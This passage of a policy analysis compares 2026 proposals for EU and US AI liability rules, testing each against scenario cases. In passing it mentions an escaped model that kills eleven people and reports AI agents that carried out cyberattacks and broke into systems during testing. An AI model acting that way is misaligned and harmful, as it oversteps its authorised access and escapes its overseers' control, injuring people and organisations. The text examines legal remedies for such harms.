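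Bertolini's proposal would help most in the outage case. Families would not have to prove a defect, and businesses could perhaps claim their 14 billion euros of lost profits, because the proposal does not limit the types of damage. Legislators would probably have to decide expressly whether to cover lost profits, given how many claims that would allow. Bertolini wants victims to deal with one responsible company, which could then recover its costs from others in the supply chain. However, it is possible that neither that company nor its insurer would have 20 billion euros.

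The proposal covers only high-risk systems, which leaves a large gap. A general-purpose chatbot and an unreleased research model would usually fall outside that category, so the victims in the attack case and the escaped-model case would gain nothing. Adding general-purpose models, as the 2024 parliamentary study suggested for the AI Liability Directive, would largely solve this. Neither the proposal nor this extension would compensate a society for the loss of trustworthy information in the slow-harm case.

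### Proposals made in 2026

The agent incidents revived the debate, and much of Parliament's discussion of global AI rules in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026 concerned liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Reviving the 2022 text would mainly help businesses and others who already have a claim under national law but cannot prove it.

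Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. From 9 December the Directive treats sellers of AI in much the same way as makers of chargers, so her proposal matters more for models that nobody has sold. It could close the Oregon gap if it applied to any harm in the Union, wherever the test took place. It would do little for the attack and outage cases, which involve models already on sale, unless it also changed the rules on defects or lost business.

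Benifei has not published detailed terms. He argues that without the withdrawn directive, victims will struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when an AI system makes decisions autonomously. Easier rules of proof would help the Oregon families but would not create a right to compensation where national law provides none.

Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Soares lists mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market, notification of incidents, and liability requirements, but does not specify what the liability requirements would be. Notification would help in the escaped-model case, where victims may not know that a model was involved. Tests before market entry would not cover a model that its developer never intends to sell.

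According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would cover the escaped-model case and perhaps some versions of the outage case, but not a chemical attack by a person who used a chatbot for advice.

It is unclear how firmly OpenAI supports the idea. In April it had backed an American state bill to limit liability for catastrophic harm (Love, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). The company's list of policy requests in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) includes prompt written notice to organisations whose systems a model has broken into during testing, but no liability rule.

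The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophes. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, 1 billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack and outage cases would easily qualify, and families would not have to prove a defect. The escaped-model case, with eleven deaths, would qualify only if disabling a hospital counted as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A drawback of any such threshold is that the family of someone who died in an accident with 99 deaths might have to prove far more than if one more person had died.

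### Whether existing law is enough

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, opposed new liability rules in the October debate. She argued that the Act, parts of which do not apply yet, already gives the Union a full rulebook, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Jahangir noted that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

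The AI Act may prevent some disasters, but it provides no compensation for those it fails to prevent. The argument that existing law makes the AI Liability Directive unnecessary is stronger when it includes the revised Product Liability Directive and national law. The European Parliament's consumer protection committee made this argument in 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*. The committee considered the AI Liability Directive redundant, objected that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios without market data, and warned of predatory lawsuits. A Liberal member had similarly said in an earlier debate that stakeholders knew of no case that current law would not cover (Agence Europe).

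Voss replied that the member states have 27 different liability laws. For example, the bakery in the outage case would be compensated for its loss in France but would get almost nothing for the same loss in Germany. Bertolini also considers it misleading to look for cases that no law covers, since general rules can be stretched to fit most new harms, though unpredictably and at great expense.

The objection that these scenarios are hypothetical has also become weaker. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic had described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Opponents could fairly answer that the lawsuit shows existing law at work, but victims still would not know whether they would win.

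The two sides also disagree about the effect on innovation. *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (Lagodinsky, 2025) argues that scrapping the rules would bring about the result the Commission wanted to avoid. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, points out in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that liability rules apply only after harm occurs and do not require companies to change their designs. This somewhat understates the rules' effect, because companies that expect to pay for accidents should want to change their designs.

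Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last concern is plausible because a developer that must pay for harm caused by its customers' products may prefer to build those products itself. The concern about open-source models is also serious, because their developers cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release. Supporters of strict liability could reply that this lack of control also justifies strict rules for very dangerous open models.

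A new European law would take years. The revised Product Liability Directive took a little over four years to go from the Commission's proposal to its first day of application. At the same pace, a law proposed in January 2027 would first apply in the spring of 2031.
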